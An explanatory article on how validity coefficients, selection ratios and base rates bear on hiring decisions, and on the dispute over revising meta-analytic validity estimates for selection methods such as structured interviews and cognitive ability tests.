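# Why the best available predictor can still be weak: validity coefficients, base rates and hiring decisions

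## What a validity coefficient is, and what "best predictor" leaves unsaid

In personnel selection, employers choose among job applicants using tests, interviews, references and records of past work. Since the first decade of the twentieth century, psychologists have measured how well each of these predicts job performance, and they usually report the result as a validity coefficient, written r. This is the correlation between what the employer knew when choosing and how well the person later performed, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The coefficient for a single test seldom exceeds .40, so a method can be the best available predictor of job performance and still predict it only loosely. Arguments about hiring often go wrong because people take "best" to mean "good" or "weak" to mean "useless".

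### One employer, 100 applicants, 10 posts

Suppose a firm with 10 posts to fill interviews all 100 applicants, asks them the same questions and marks the answers with a fixed scoring key. The interview score is a predictor, meaning any information available at the time of hiring that the firm uses to forecast an outcome. That outcome is the criterion, here the rating out of five that a supervisor gives each worker after a year.

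The firm's selection ratio and base rate don't depend on the interview. The selection ratio is the share of applicants the firm hires, here 10 of 100, or .10. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a summary of 85 years of research, puts the usual range at .30 to .70, so this firm is choosier than most. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would perform satisfactorily if hired. If it is .50, a firm that picked ten applicants at random would hire five satisfactory workers on average.

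To connect scores with ratings, the firm needs a common scale. It can use the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. When scores follow a bell-shaped curve, 68 percent of people fall within one standard deviation of the average (Allred, 1991, *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*). Suppose interview scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and job ratings would average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 if the firm hired every applicant. An applicant who scores 65 is then 1.5 standard deviations above average on the interview, and a worker rated 3.5 is one standard deviation above average on the job.

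The correlation, r, is the average over everybody of each person's score multiplied by their rating, both in standard units. The product is positive for people who are above average on both or below average on both, and negative for people who are high on one and low on the other. If the positive and negative products cancel out, r is 0, and if high scorers tend to do worse, r is negative. The firm cannot calculate r for its own 100 applicants because it will never see ratings for the 90 it turns away, so it has to rely on earlier studies. In this example, r is .40 among applicants like these.

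The forecast follows from one line:

expected performance = r × score (both in standard units)

For the applicant with 65, that gives .40 × 1.5 = 0.6 standard units above average, a rating of 3.3. Inferential Thinking's *The Regression Line*, a chapter in an online textbook, derives the rule from the heights of parents and their grown children, where r is .32, and stresses that it describes averages. Applicants who score 65 would have an average rating of 3.3, but some would do much better and some much worse. The rule works well when a plot of scores against ratings forms a rough oval, but it can mislead otherwise. Allred made up two data sets, each with an r of .65. In one, all the high scorers performed well while the low scorers' performance varied widely. In the other, performance was more predictable for the low scorers.

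Without any predictor, the firm's best forecast is the group average of 3.0 for everyone, which is also what the rule gives when r is 0. The table applies the rule to several values of r. The last column assumes that scores follow the bell curve, so the ten highest of 100 average about 1.73 standard units above the mean.

| r | Forecast rating for an applicant who scores 65 | Forecast average rating of the ten highest scorers |
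|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as a lottery) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| .05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| .19 | 3.14 | 3.16 |
| .40 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| .96 | 3.72 | 3.83 |

### Rank and size

The best predictor in a set is stronger than the others, but it can still be weak. Allred's other invented data sets illustrate correlations of different sizes. Each has 1,000 people marked from 0 to 50 on a test and on performance. At r = .96, the points lie close to a line. At r = .19, people who scored 3 on the test had performance marks anywhere from 0 to 50, and so did people who scored 43. Yet a test with r = .19 would be the best predictor in any set where the others had r = .10.

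Predictors can also keep their rank while their validity coefficients fall. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined decades of studies and found that earlier researchers had corrected the coefficients upwards by too much. Structured interviews, the kind the firm uses, moved into first place. Most of the methods that had ranked high still did, but their average r fell by .10 to .20.

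A method can be called best only in comparison with particular rivals. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) describes 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon whose professors rated them some years after admission. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated .19 with those ratings. A formula that combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, using weights fitted to the data, correlated .38, so it was the better of the two. When Dawes gave the three items equal weight instead, the correlation was .48, and the fitted formula was no longer the best even though its own correlation had not changed.

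Which predictor ranks first can also depend on whether one compares averages or the low ends of their ranges. In a later article for practitioners, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues report an average r of .42 for structured interviews, with a range of .18 to .66 excluding the lowest and highest tenth of settings. Scored questionnaires about a person's life history average slightly less, .38, but their range starts at .26. An employer who mainly wants to avoid a method that predicts poorly could reasonably put the questionnaire first.

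The ranking of predictors can change with the outcome being predicted. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, which researchers have since revised, structured interviews predicted job performance clearly better than unstructured ones (.51 against .38), but the two predicted performance in training about equally well (.34 and .36). Sackett and colleagues no longer rank tests of general mental ability near the top for predicting overall job performance, but they still call them the best available predictor for jobs that involve long and expensive training. They add that nobody has yet rechecked the training figures for the fault they found in the job performance figures.

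The pool of applicants matters just as much. A work sample test, in which the applicant does a piece of the job such as repairing a set of defective motors, ranks high in most lists, but it is useless for school-leavers who have never held the tools. Even where a test does apply, its validity can fall after an earlier round of screening. One of Allred's tests had r = .52 across everyone, .39 among those who cleared a cut-off of 10, and .28 among those who cleared a cut-off of 20. If the firm had already used that test to screen applicants, its interview, with r = .40, would probably be the better predictor for the people left, even though the test was better for the full pool.

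Last, the information has to exist before the decision. Co-worker ratings did well in Schmidt and Hunter's list, at .49, but outside applicants have no co-workers at the company to rate them. Dawes remarks that a graduate school would really like to forecast something like "professional self-actualization", but would have to wait at least twenty years after the degree to check its forecasts.

### "It is the best predictor, so it is good evidence about this person"

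Suppose the firm's manager reasons that the interview is the best predictor available, so a score of 65 is good evidence about how this applicant will perform. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. No available method has a higher r than the interview.
2. An r as high as the interview's is high enough to make one score good evidence about one person.
3. So this applicant's score is good evidence about this applicant.

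The manager states line 1 but leaves out line 2. The interview could be the best predictor in the set at any r in the table. The score moves the forecast from 3.00 to 3.72 when r is .96, to 3.30 when r is .40, and to only 3.04 when r is .05, a shift too small for a supervisor to notice. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on line 2, which is about size, and evidence for line 1 can't establish line 2.

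Whether .40 satisfies line 2 depends on what the manager means by good evidence. In a 1999 guide for employers, the US Department of Labor labels any r above .35 "very beneficial". That fairly describes what such a test does for an employer over many hires, but it is easily misread as a claim about an individual candidate. The guide also warns that no single test can fully predict performance, because success depends on many things.

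Philosophers of science discuss a mistake similar to the manager's. Inference to the best explanation is the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén) recounts Bas van Fraassen's objection that there may be no reason to think any of the available hypotheses is true, so the winner may just be the best of a bad lot. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only once the reasoner has certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. Applied to hiring, this is roughly line 2, that the firm has to know something about the quality of the available predictors before being the best of them counts for much.

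The parallel is imperfect, though, because a firm with ten posts to fill has to pick ten people somehow, while a scientist with a bad lot of hypotheses can suspend judgement and keep looking. The firm may therefore be right to use the best predictor it has, even if all of them are weak.

### "It is weak, so ignore it"

The opposite mistake is at least as common. It goes:

1. The interview's r is only .40.
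2. Some other way of choosing would do better.
3. So the firm should set the interview scores aside.

Dawes quotes a dean who looked at the Oregon results, correlations of about .4 for the formula and .2 for the committee, and wrote "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that 16 percent of the variance (the squared correlation, which measures how much of the spread in performance a predictor accounts for) is better than 4 percent. He was more struck by the dean's assumption that somebody could somehow predict the other 84 percent. When one method predicts poorly, Dawes says, people reasonably think that another *might* do better, but then come to believe that another *will*, which does not follow.

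If the dean's arithmetic makes both .4 and .2 worthless, it also makes the committee's careful reading of files worthless. The consistent choice would then be to draw lots, but people who argue this way usually want to go back to the committee.

The Oregon comparison is weak evidence on its own. A change in the committee's rating scale left Dawes with only 23 students for the .19 correlation, so the true figure could lie anywhere from below zero to above .5. His case rests on similar results across studies. In all five that he tabulates, adding up the items with equal weights predicted better than the average human judge. When a university vice-president told him that he had used poor judges and that better ones would surely win, Dawes replied that critics had had 25 years to produce them.

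Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, finds the same missing premise in public policy. In 1990 a US national commission on testing recommended that nobody make important decisions about individuals from test scores alone, because scores are "imperfect measures". Highhouse writes that no one disputes the imperfection. But the commission assumed that adding other information to the score would correct it, when it might make the decision worse. Highhouse traces the habit to a belief that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly, which makes any visible error look like a defect in the test and a reason to try something else.

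Line 2 is sometimes true. A firm that has a better method should use it instead. A weak predictor can also cost more money than it brings in, or be unfair enough to some group of applicants to outweigh its benefits. These are good reasons to drop it, but a small r doesn't establish any of them, so each needs separate evidence.

### A best predictor of .05, and a trial that comes too late

Now suppose the firm cannot interview and has only the applicants' handwriting, their ages, and a short questionnaire with r = .05. Schmidt and Hunter list handwriting analysis at .02 and age at −.01, so the questionnaire is the best predictor of the three. It is still close to worthless as evidence about any one applicant, and the Department of Labor's guide rates validities below .11 as "unlikely to be useful".

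The questionnaire may still be worth using despite its weakness, since the only alternatives are weaker and a lottery has r = 0. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the yearly output of workers in the same job varies with a standard deviation of at least 40 percent of salary, which is at least $16,000 for a $40,000 job. Hiring the ten highest scorers would then add about .05 × $16,000 × 1.73, or nearly $1,400 a year for each hire and $14,000 for all ten. A questionnaire that costs $15 per applicant would easily pay for itself, but one that costs $150 per applicant would do so only if the ten stay longer than a year.

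The bigger worry is that the true r may not be .05. Schmidt and Hunter note that most validity studies covered 40 to 70 employees. In samples of that size, chance routinely shifts r by .12 to .16 in either direction, so a measured .05 could easily come from a questionnaire with no value, and the ranking of the three methods is little better than a guess. Estimating r to within .05 either way would take about 1,500 people. The firm would do better to choose applicants at random if the questionnaire also screened out one group more than others or annoyed people.

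The other hard case is the job trial, in which the employer takes people on with little screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. Schmidt and Hunter put its r at .44. If an excellent version reached .60, it would comfortably beat the interview, and someone might conclude that the interview is a poor way to choose.

But to use the trial on its whole pool, the firm would have to employ 100 people for half a year to fill 10 posts. The trial's validity of .60 does show that the interview misses things about people that can be detected. It doesn't support line 2 of the argument for ignoring the interview, because line 2 requires an alternative that is available when the firm makes its choice. The trial is partly available, since the firm could hire 20 people for the 10 posts, pay double the wages for some months, and choose among them by their trial results,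 but it would still need another way to pick the 20.

The trial can inform a later decision, whether to keep someone the firm has already hired. But even then, in Schmidt and Hunter's experience, supervisors dislike dismissing marginal workers so much that they gradually lower the standard, and the trial loses its value.

### What to compare a predictor with

Perfect prediction is the wrong thing to hold a predictor up against, because no employer has it as an option. The right comparison is with whatever the firm would do otherwise. Schmidt and Hunter's formula for the value of a hiring method has this built in:

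gain per hire per year = (r of new method − r of old method) × standard deviation of output × average score of those hired, in standard units

If the firm has no method at all, the old r is 0 and the comparison is with random selection. On the same $16,000, the interview is then worth about $11,000 per hire per year. If the firm already uses an informal procedure with r = .20, switching to the interview is worth half that, about $5,500. The larger figure, based on random selection, is often the one reported. *Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984) uses random selection as the baseline because it best shows how large the differences could be, and concedes in a footnote that employers rarely if ever hire that way. This baseline is fair for comparing methods with each other, but it overstates what an employer would gain by replacing a procedure that already has some validity. When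 the question is whether to add a second method to one already in use, the baseline is the first method alone.

The baseline also depends on whether the firm must fill its posts. Critics complained to Dawes that a correlation ignores the consequences of mistakes, such as turning away good students and admitting marginal ones. He answered that most selection is comparative, because a school has a fixed number of places and more applicants than it can admit, so it only needs to rank them as well as it can. He is right about the firm with ten posts that it has to fill. That firm should use the method with the highest r, however low, provided the method is worth its cost.

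If the firm can leave a post empty, or if a bad hire could injure someone, it has to ask whether the top applicant is good enough, not just better than the other 99. The size of r then matters in its own right, together with the base rate, because the alternative to hiring the best applicant is to hire nobody. The Department of Labor's guide makes a similar distinction. It advises that an employer with few applicants for low-skilled work might accept a test of modest validity, but one hiring for work where errors are dangerous and costly should want a test in the top band.

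## How hiring methods were ranked, and why the ranking changed

To compare hiring methods, an employer needs a validity coefficient for each, and few employers have enough workers to estimate their own. Psychologists therefore pool many small studies in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives larger studies more weight. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter listed such averages for 19 methods in a paper that had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. Work sample tests came first at .54. Tests of general cognitive ability, which measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes, tied with structured interviews at .51, and tests of job knowledge followed at .48. Schmidt and Hunter made the ability test central by reporting how much each other method added to its predictions.

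Schmidt and Hunter printed only corrected validities, which were much higher than the correlations found in the original studies. The average observed validity was .28 for both ability tests and structured interviews. The recent dispute is mostly about one of the corrections.

### From .28 to .51

The ability figure comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service tested in more than 700 studies over several decades. In most of them, researchers tested people who already had the job and compared their scores with a supervisor's ratings. In 1983, John Hunter analysed 515 of the studies and sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity. Schmidt and Hunter used the middle level, where the average observed validity was .28, and kept Hunter's two corrections.

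The first correction deals with the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and the error in their ratings hides part of any real relation with the test. The usual remedy is to divide the observed validity by the square root of the criterion reliability, which Hunter took to be .60:

.28 ÷ √.60 = .36

The second deals with range restriction. A study of employees leaves out the applicants whom the employer turned away, so the scores may lie closer together than the applicants' scores did, and that lowers the correlation. To undo the effect, a researcher needs U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the workers in the study. The standard formula is:

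r among applicants = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Hunter used a U of 1.5. With r = .36, the formula gives .50. Hunter calculated .51, which is 42 percent higher than .36. About two thirds of the increase from .28 to .51 therefore depends on this value of U.

### How hiring narrows the scores

U depends on how the employer chose its workers. Suppose the firm with 100 applicants and 10 posts hires the ten highest scorers on its interview. The standard deviation of the scores is 10 among all applicants, but only about 4 among people from the top tenth. Their scores differ so little that differences in their performance come mostly from other things. If r were .40 among applicants, it would be about .18 in a large group of people hired this way.

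Suppose the firm chose its ten by some older method and interviewed them only later, for a study. If the older method correlates .50 with the interview, their interview scores would have a standard deviation of about 9, nearly as large as the applicants'. Sackett and colleagues calculated this narrowing for many combinations and checked the results by simulating a million cases. The table shows some of their results as the spread of test scores among those hired divided by the spread among applicants.

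| What the employer chose on | Hires 50% | Hires 30% | Hires 10% | Hires 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | .60 | .52 | .41 | .37 |
| A method correlating .90 with the test | .69 | .63 | .56 | .55 |
| A method correlating .70 with the test | .83 | .80 | .76 | .76 |
| A method correlating .50 with the test | .92 | .90 | .89 | .89 |
| A method correlating .30 with the test | .97 | .97 | .96 | .96 |

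Hiring people on a test removes about half the spread in their test scores at ordinary selection ratios, while hiring them on another method that correlates .50 with the test removes about a tenth. Sackett and colleagues looked for the highest correlations between different kinds of selection method and found none above the .50 range. Ability tests, for instance, correlate .50 with life-history questionnaires and .30 with structured interviews. Hunter's U of 1.5 means that the spread among people hired was .67 of the spread among applicants. Even if employers took only one applicant in twenty, the old hiring method would have to correlate about .80 with the new test to reduce the spread that much.

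Researchers measured U mainly in the studies where it was likely to be large. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later collect ratings for those who were hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees, who were almost never hired on the basis of that test. Estimates of U come from predictive studies because only those include applicants' scores for comparison, but about 80 percent of validity studies are concurrent. One European meta-analysis of ability tests had estimates of U for 20 of its 120 studies, averaging 1.61. The researchers applied that average to all 120 studies, which raised the validity from .40 to .62, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees.

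Some researchers had no applicant scores and estimated U from the hiring rate, assuming that employers had chosen on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against data on the SAT, the American college admission test, at 174 colleges. The colleges admitted 62 percent of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average U was 1.2. For a set of interview studies, other researchers assumed that employers had hired 5 percent of applicants, and arrived at a validity of .70 for structured interviews.

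Hunter had neither applicant scores nor hiring rates, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated them as the applicants for each one. That pool is too varied, since people who apply for the same job resemble each other more than they resemble the whole workforce. The correction for this is about 10 percent of the standard deviation, according to a later comparison, so it explains only part of his large U. In a second batch of 264 studies with the same test battery and procedures, the spread of scores among workers was .94 of the spread among applicants, and U was 1.06.

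### Down to .31, and then to .22

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula for range restriction but object to the values that researchers put into it. Where they found no sound basis for a value of U, they made no correction, a rule they call conservative estimation. They reasoned that a slight underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate. For the ability test, this rule removes the last step, the correction for range restriction, and leaves a validity of .36.

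They then widened the data beyond jobs of medium complexity, since the figures for other methods cover all kinds of jobs. The first batch of test battery studies gave .32 and the second .27, with about 38,000 people in each. The European meta-analysis gave .40 with 9,554 people, and a British one gave .28 with 2,469. The average, weighted by the number of people, is .31. The estimate for the ability test therefore fell by .20, of which .15 came from dropping the range restriction correction and .05 from the wider data.

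Even the .31 estimate for ability may be out of date. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, an article for practitioners, that the studies behind Schmidt and Hunter's ability figure were all at least 50 years old. An analysis of studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, found an average observed validity of .16. Correcting all the studies for error in the performance ratings, and the predictive studies for range restriction, raises it to .22. Sackett and colleagues relay a suggestion that validity may have fallen because factory jobs dominated the old data, while employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of performance, and these depend less on ability.

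Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, suggest that applicants have changed as well. They compared 649 validity coefficients for ability tests from four periods and found a steep fall in both observed and corrected values. At the extremes, ability accounted for 42.3 percent of the variance in performance in the older data and 2.6 percent in the recent data, equivalent to correlations of about .65 and .16. Applicants for the same occupation had also become more alike in ability scores. Steel and Fariborzi attribute this to rising education and employers' degree requirements, which mean that much of the sorting by ability happens before anyone applies. As a result, they calculate, corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about three quarters of cases.

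If they are right, an employer should use the low recent figure, because an employer can choose only among the people who apply. This would not mean that ability matters less to the work itself. If a firm dropped its degree requirement, it might draw a more varied pool, and the same test might then predict better.

### The revised list

The next table compares the 1998 estimates with the revised ones. The last column gives the range that should contain the true validity in 80 percent of settings, after allowing for chance differences between samples.

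| Predictor | 1998 | Revised average | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored from data | .35 | .38 | .26 to .50 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 |
| Assessment centre | .37 | .29 | .17 to .41 |
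| Situational judgement test | none | .26 | .13 to .39 |
| Match between interests and job | .10 | .24 | −.08 to .56 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored by judgement | none | .22 | .14 to .30 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

Integrity tests are questionnaires about honesty and dependability. In an assessment centre, candidates complete a series of simulated work tasks, usually for management posts. In a situational judgement test, applicants choose a response to a described problem at work. Answers to a life-history questionnaire can be scored using data on which answers were associated with good performance among earlier workers, or using someone's judgement about which answers should matter.

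Range restriction explains only some of the changes. Work samples fell furthest, by .21, because a newer meta-analysis replaced a review that predated meta-analysis. The figure for experience fell because the old one measured time in the current job, but employers need to know about experience gained before hiring. The figure for interests rose because researchers now measure how well a person's interests fit the job. Co-worker ratings and job trials are no longer in the comparison. Many of the co-worker studies tested how well the ratings predicted a supervisor's view of some trait, such as industriousness, instead of job performance. The job trial figure came from a 1972 technical report on the petroleum industry that gave only an average.

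Since the revision, Sackett and colleagues have raised their validity estimate for assessment centres to .33, the same as for work samples. They had corrected for error in performance ratings as if employers used assessment centres for all kinds of jobs, but employers use them mostly for managers, and performance ratings of managers are less reliable.

An average can also hide an unresolved disagreement. Two meta-analyses of integrity tests, each with about 7,000 applicants, estimated validities of .44 and .18. Researchers who reexamined both could not explain the difference, partly because neither was published in enough detail. The .31 in the table is the average of the two estimates, and neither study supports it on its own.

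### What one employer can expect

An employer that adopts structured interviews could reasonably get a validity of .20 or of .60, because structured interviews vary in quality. A firm that bases its questions on a careful study of the job and trains its interviewers will probably do better than one that takes shortcuts. There is some direct evidence from assessment centres that how a method is carried out affects its validity. They predict better when both psychologists and managers assess the candidates than when only one group does.

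Studies also differ in what they count as job performance, which adds to the spread. "Overall job performance" sometimes means only how much work a person does and how well, and sometimes includes helping colleagues and turning up on time. Many studies don't record which. These differences can reverse a ranking. Separate meta-analyses had put the validity of ability tests at .51 and of assessment centres at .37. When researchers used only studies in which the same people took both and were judged on the same ratings, the figures were .44 for assessment centres and .22 for ability tests. Earlier studies of ability had looked almost entirely at task performance, while the assessment centre studies had used a broader measure. The whole list compares results from separate meta-analyses, so small differences in rank deserve little weight.

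Sackett and colleagues recommend that employers look beyond the average by checking the original meta-analysis for results on similar jobs and finding individual studies in similar firms. A conscientiousness questionnaire that asks how people behave at work has an average validity of only .25. It still ranks second by the low end of its range, just behind the data-scored life-history questionnaire, because results from its 22 samples varied no more than chance would produce.

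### The case for larger corrections

Several researchers think that Sackett and colleagues went too far. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that the method originally used to hire workers could plausibly correlate as much as .90 with the new test, and that it isn't unusual for employers to hire 30 percent of applicants or fewer. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that hiring narrows the spread of scores more for some predictors than others. They report that the spread among workers is about .70 of the spread among applicants for ability tests and about .90 for personality questionnaires. If so, leaving out the correction lowers the validity estimates for ability tests the most. They also note that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean that there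 was none. They propose estimating the applicants' spread by taking the spread among applicants nationwide and reducing it, because people who apply for the same job tend to be similar.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they favour correction whenever a researcher has the necessary information. However, studies of current employees rarely record how the employer chose them. Sackett and colleagues agree that some settings would restrict the range heavily, but think these are too uncommon to account for most of the data. The second batch of test battery studies supports their view, since a spread of .94 is hard to reconcile with a typical .70.

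Oh and colleagues also infer that range restriction affects predictive and concurrent studies about equally, because older reviews found about the same observed validity in both. If it affected predictive studies more, they should show lower correlations. But the two kinds of study differ in other ways that could cancel out a difference in restriction. Employees who take a test for research may not try hard, and applicants have more reason to fake their answers on a personality questionnaire.

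The strongest objection seems to be that of Oh and colleagues, who say that the formula Sackett and colleagues used for indirect restriction understates how much restriction lowers the correlation. The formula assumes that the old hiring method is related to performance only through what the new test measures. An old method that predicted performance in its own right would also have removed many of the poor performers, which lowers the correlation further. Suppose the firm from the earlier example hires one applicant in ten by an old method that correlates .50 with the interview. If the old method's validity was .20, the interview's r falls from .40 among applicants to .36 among those hired. If it was .40, the interview's r falls to .28. The spread of interview scores among those hired is about 9 in both cases.

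So the correlation can be noticeably reduced even when scores are spread almost as widely as usual, and the reduction is larger when the employer's earlier choices were better. Making no correction is a small mistake for firms that used to hire on loose impressions, which predict weakly, and a larger one for firms that already chose well. Since most studies don't report the earlier method, nobody knows what share of the data comes from each kind of firm.

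The next table shows how different assumptions change the estimated validity of the ability test and the structured interview. The second row shows the most that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible. The rows below it apply the standard formula given earlier.

| Assumption about past studies | Ability test | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no correction for range restriction | .31 | .42 |
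| Old hiring method correlated .50 with the predictor, and employers hired 5% | .34 | .45 |
| Ability scores narrowed to .70, interview scores not | .42 | .42 |
| Both narrowed to .70 | .42 | .55 |
| Both narrowed to .70, ability data from this century only | .29 | .55 |

The ability test matches the interview only if hiring narrowed the range of ability scores a great deal and that of interview scores hardly at all. It could then overtake the interview, because a formula designed for indirect range restriction would raise its estimated validity to about .53, assuming the test has a reliability of .80. When both predictors are treated the same way, the interview stays ahead. Its lead is widest with recent data, but the interview studies are mostly older, and a fair comparison would need recent studies of both.

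### Treating every method alike

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) examine the ranking as a whole in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. Sackett and colleagues corrected some methods' figures for range restriction but not others, so a gap between two methods may reflect a real difference, a difference in range restriction or a difference in whether the figures were corrected. For example, integrity tests and ability tests tie at .31, but only the integrity figure includes the correction. Without it, that figure would be .25.

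Bobko and colleagues also complain that the list mixes what a method measures with how it measures it. Cognitive ability is a characteristic of a person, whereas an interview is a procedure that can measure ability, knowledge, manners or anything else. A structured interview full of reasoning problems may be valid because it measures cognitive ability. Under their alternative, called considered estimation, researchers would correct all methods in the same way, break down each procedure by what it measures, and report how much the results change under other assumptions.

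In their reply, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) say that they used "conservative estimation" only to mean not making corrections without a sound basis, and that most of the complaints concern other choices. As for the mixing of characteristics and procedures, they had already said in their original article that they wanted the practical value of methods as employers use them. That is a reasonable aim for someone deciding which method to buy, but Bobko and colleagues still have a good point about explanation, because the list doesn't explain why interviews predict well.

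Treating every method alike is difficult, because applying one value of U to all of them would repeat the original mistake, and using a separate value for each requires applicant data that most studies lack. Another option is to correct nothing. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower estimates but calls any use of corrected validities in selection dubious. Without corrections, the average validities are .32 for structured interviews, .31 for job knowledge tests, .30 for data-scored life-history questionnaires, .26 for work samples, .24 for ability tests and .18 for integrity tests. This order is almost the same as in the revised list, which is some evidence that the corrections did not create it.

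Researchers still dispute the revision. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, thinks it depends on too many subjective decisions. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that a low validity for ability tests leads to paradoxes. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have since defended using the tests in hiring and admissions, in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The dispute has also reached other fields. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of tests for choosing medical and other health students, leaves its correlations uncorrected because researchers disagree so widely about how much to correct them. Sackett and colleagues' approach implies raising them by up to 30 percent, and their critics' by anything from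 30 to over 70 percent. For every 179 places offered, the expected gain from using the test is 18 better candidates with no correction, 23 with a 30 percent correction and 30 with a 70 percent correction.

The dispute matters most to employers deciding whether to include an ability test. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a combination of six common methods with and without an ability test. On the old figures, leaving out the test cut the validity from .66 to .46. On the revised figures, it fell only from .61 to .56. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion across many combinations, and also finds that leaving out the test makes the hiring rates of Black and white applicants much less unequal. The average gap between the two groups is .79 standard deviations on ability tests and .23 on structured interviews. These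 calculations assume the revised validities are correct. If the critics are right about ability tests, leaving them out reduces validity by more than these calculations show.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Any list sorted by validity has another problem, which would remain if everyone agreed about corrections. Suppose a researcher tries out ten questionnaires, each on 100 people, and every one of them has a true validity of .20. Chance moves a correlation from a sample of 100 by about .10 in either direction, so the ten results will differ. The highest of ten such results lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the truth:

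.20 + 1.54 × .096 ≈ .35

The winning questionnaire looks nearly twice as good as it is, and the worst one, at around .05, looks useless. This can happen without any error or cheating, because the researcher picked the winner for its high result, and a lucky sample can produce a high result. If the researcher repeatedly tested the winner on new samples of 100 people, the results would average .20.

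The inflation shrinks as samples grow. The best of the ten questionnaires would appear to have a validity of .39 with 60 people per questionnaire, a typical size for the studies behind these lists, but only .25 with 1,000.

Even when one questionnaire really is better than the others, a small trial will often fail to identify it. If nine have a true validity of .20 and the tenth has .30, the tenth will show the highest validity only about one time in three when each sample has 100 people. An employer that tries several methods in a small trial and adopts the winner should therefore expect a lower validity than the trial showed, and should check the winner on a fresh group before relying on the number.

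The large meta-analyses are much less affected by this because they pool thousands of people. But the gap between the top two methods in the revised list could easily be due to chance. Structured interviews have an average validity of .42 over 105 samples, and job knowledge tests average .40 over 59. Because validity varies so much between settings, each average is uncertain by nearly .02.

Choices between analyses can inflate a figure in the same way as choices between tests. The 1998 estimate of .51 for structured interviews came from the 36 of 106 available results in which supervisors had rated workers specially for the research. All 106 together gave .44. Using the smaller set is defensible, since supervisors may rate more frankly when the ratings don't affect pay or promotion. But a researcher who tried both sets and kept the higher estimate would also have reported .51.

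## Why every predictor of job performance is limited

No method in the revised list has an average validity above .42, even after a correction for errors in the performance ratings. Three things could explain why all the predictors are this weak. The tests may measure applicants badly, because two interviewers score the same answer differently or nobody asks about something that matters. The ratings may measure performance badly, so that even a perfect test would appear inaccurate. Or performance may depend on things that nobody can know on the day of hiring, such as which manager the new worker gets, how the team treats newcomers, or a later illness in the family.

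An employer needs to know which of these is at work, because a better test helps only where the tests are at fault.

### Two supervisors, one worker

Suppose the firm with 10 posts asks a second supervisor, who knows the work equally well, to rate the same people. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is the criterion reliability. The standard model treats each rating as the worker's true performance plus random error, and "true performance" here means whatever supervisors in general would agree on. On this model, the reliability is also a share of variance:

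reliability = variance of true performance ÷ variance of ratings

The firm's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their variance is 0.25. If the reliability is .60, true performance accounts for 0.15 of that and error for 0.10. A worker whom the first supervisor rates at 3.5 would get 3.3 from the second, on average.

Since the error is random, no test can predict it. The best imaginable test would match true performance exactly, and even that test would correlate with the ratings only as well as true performance does. That correlation is the standard deviation of true performance divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, here .39 ÷ .50, which is the square root of the reliability:

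highest possible observed r = √reliability

The ceiling on observed validity is .77 when the reliability of the performance ratings is .60, and .50 when it is .25. The correction for errors in the ratings divides the observed validity by this ceiling. Shen, Cucina and colleagues point out in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* that a corrected validity is the fraction of the ceiling that a test reaches. The ability test's observed validity of .24 is 31 percent of .77, so its corrected validity is .31.

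The ceiling can fail when, as is common, the same manager interviews applicants and later rates the ones the firm hired. The manager's likes and dislikes may affect both the interview scores and the ratings, so the interview can predict part of what the model treats as error. The model also goes wrong when supervisors share a prejudice, because their ratings will agree and the formula will count the prejudice as true performance.

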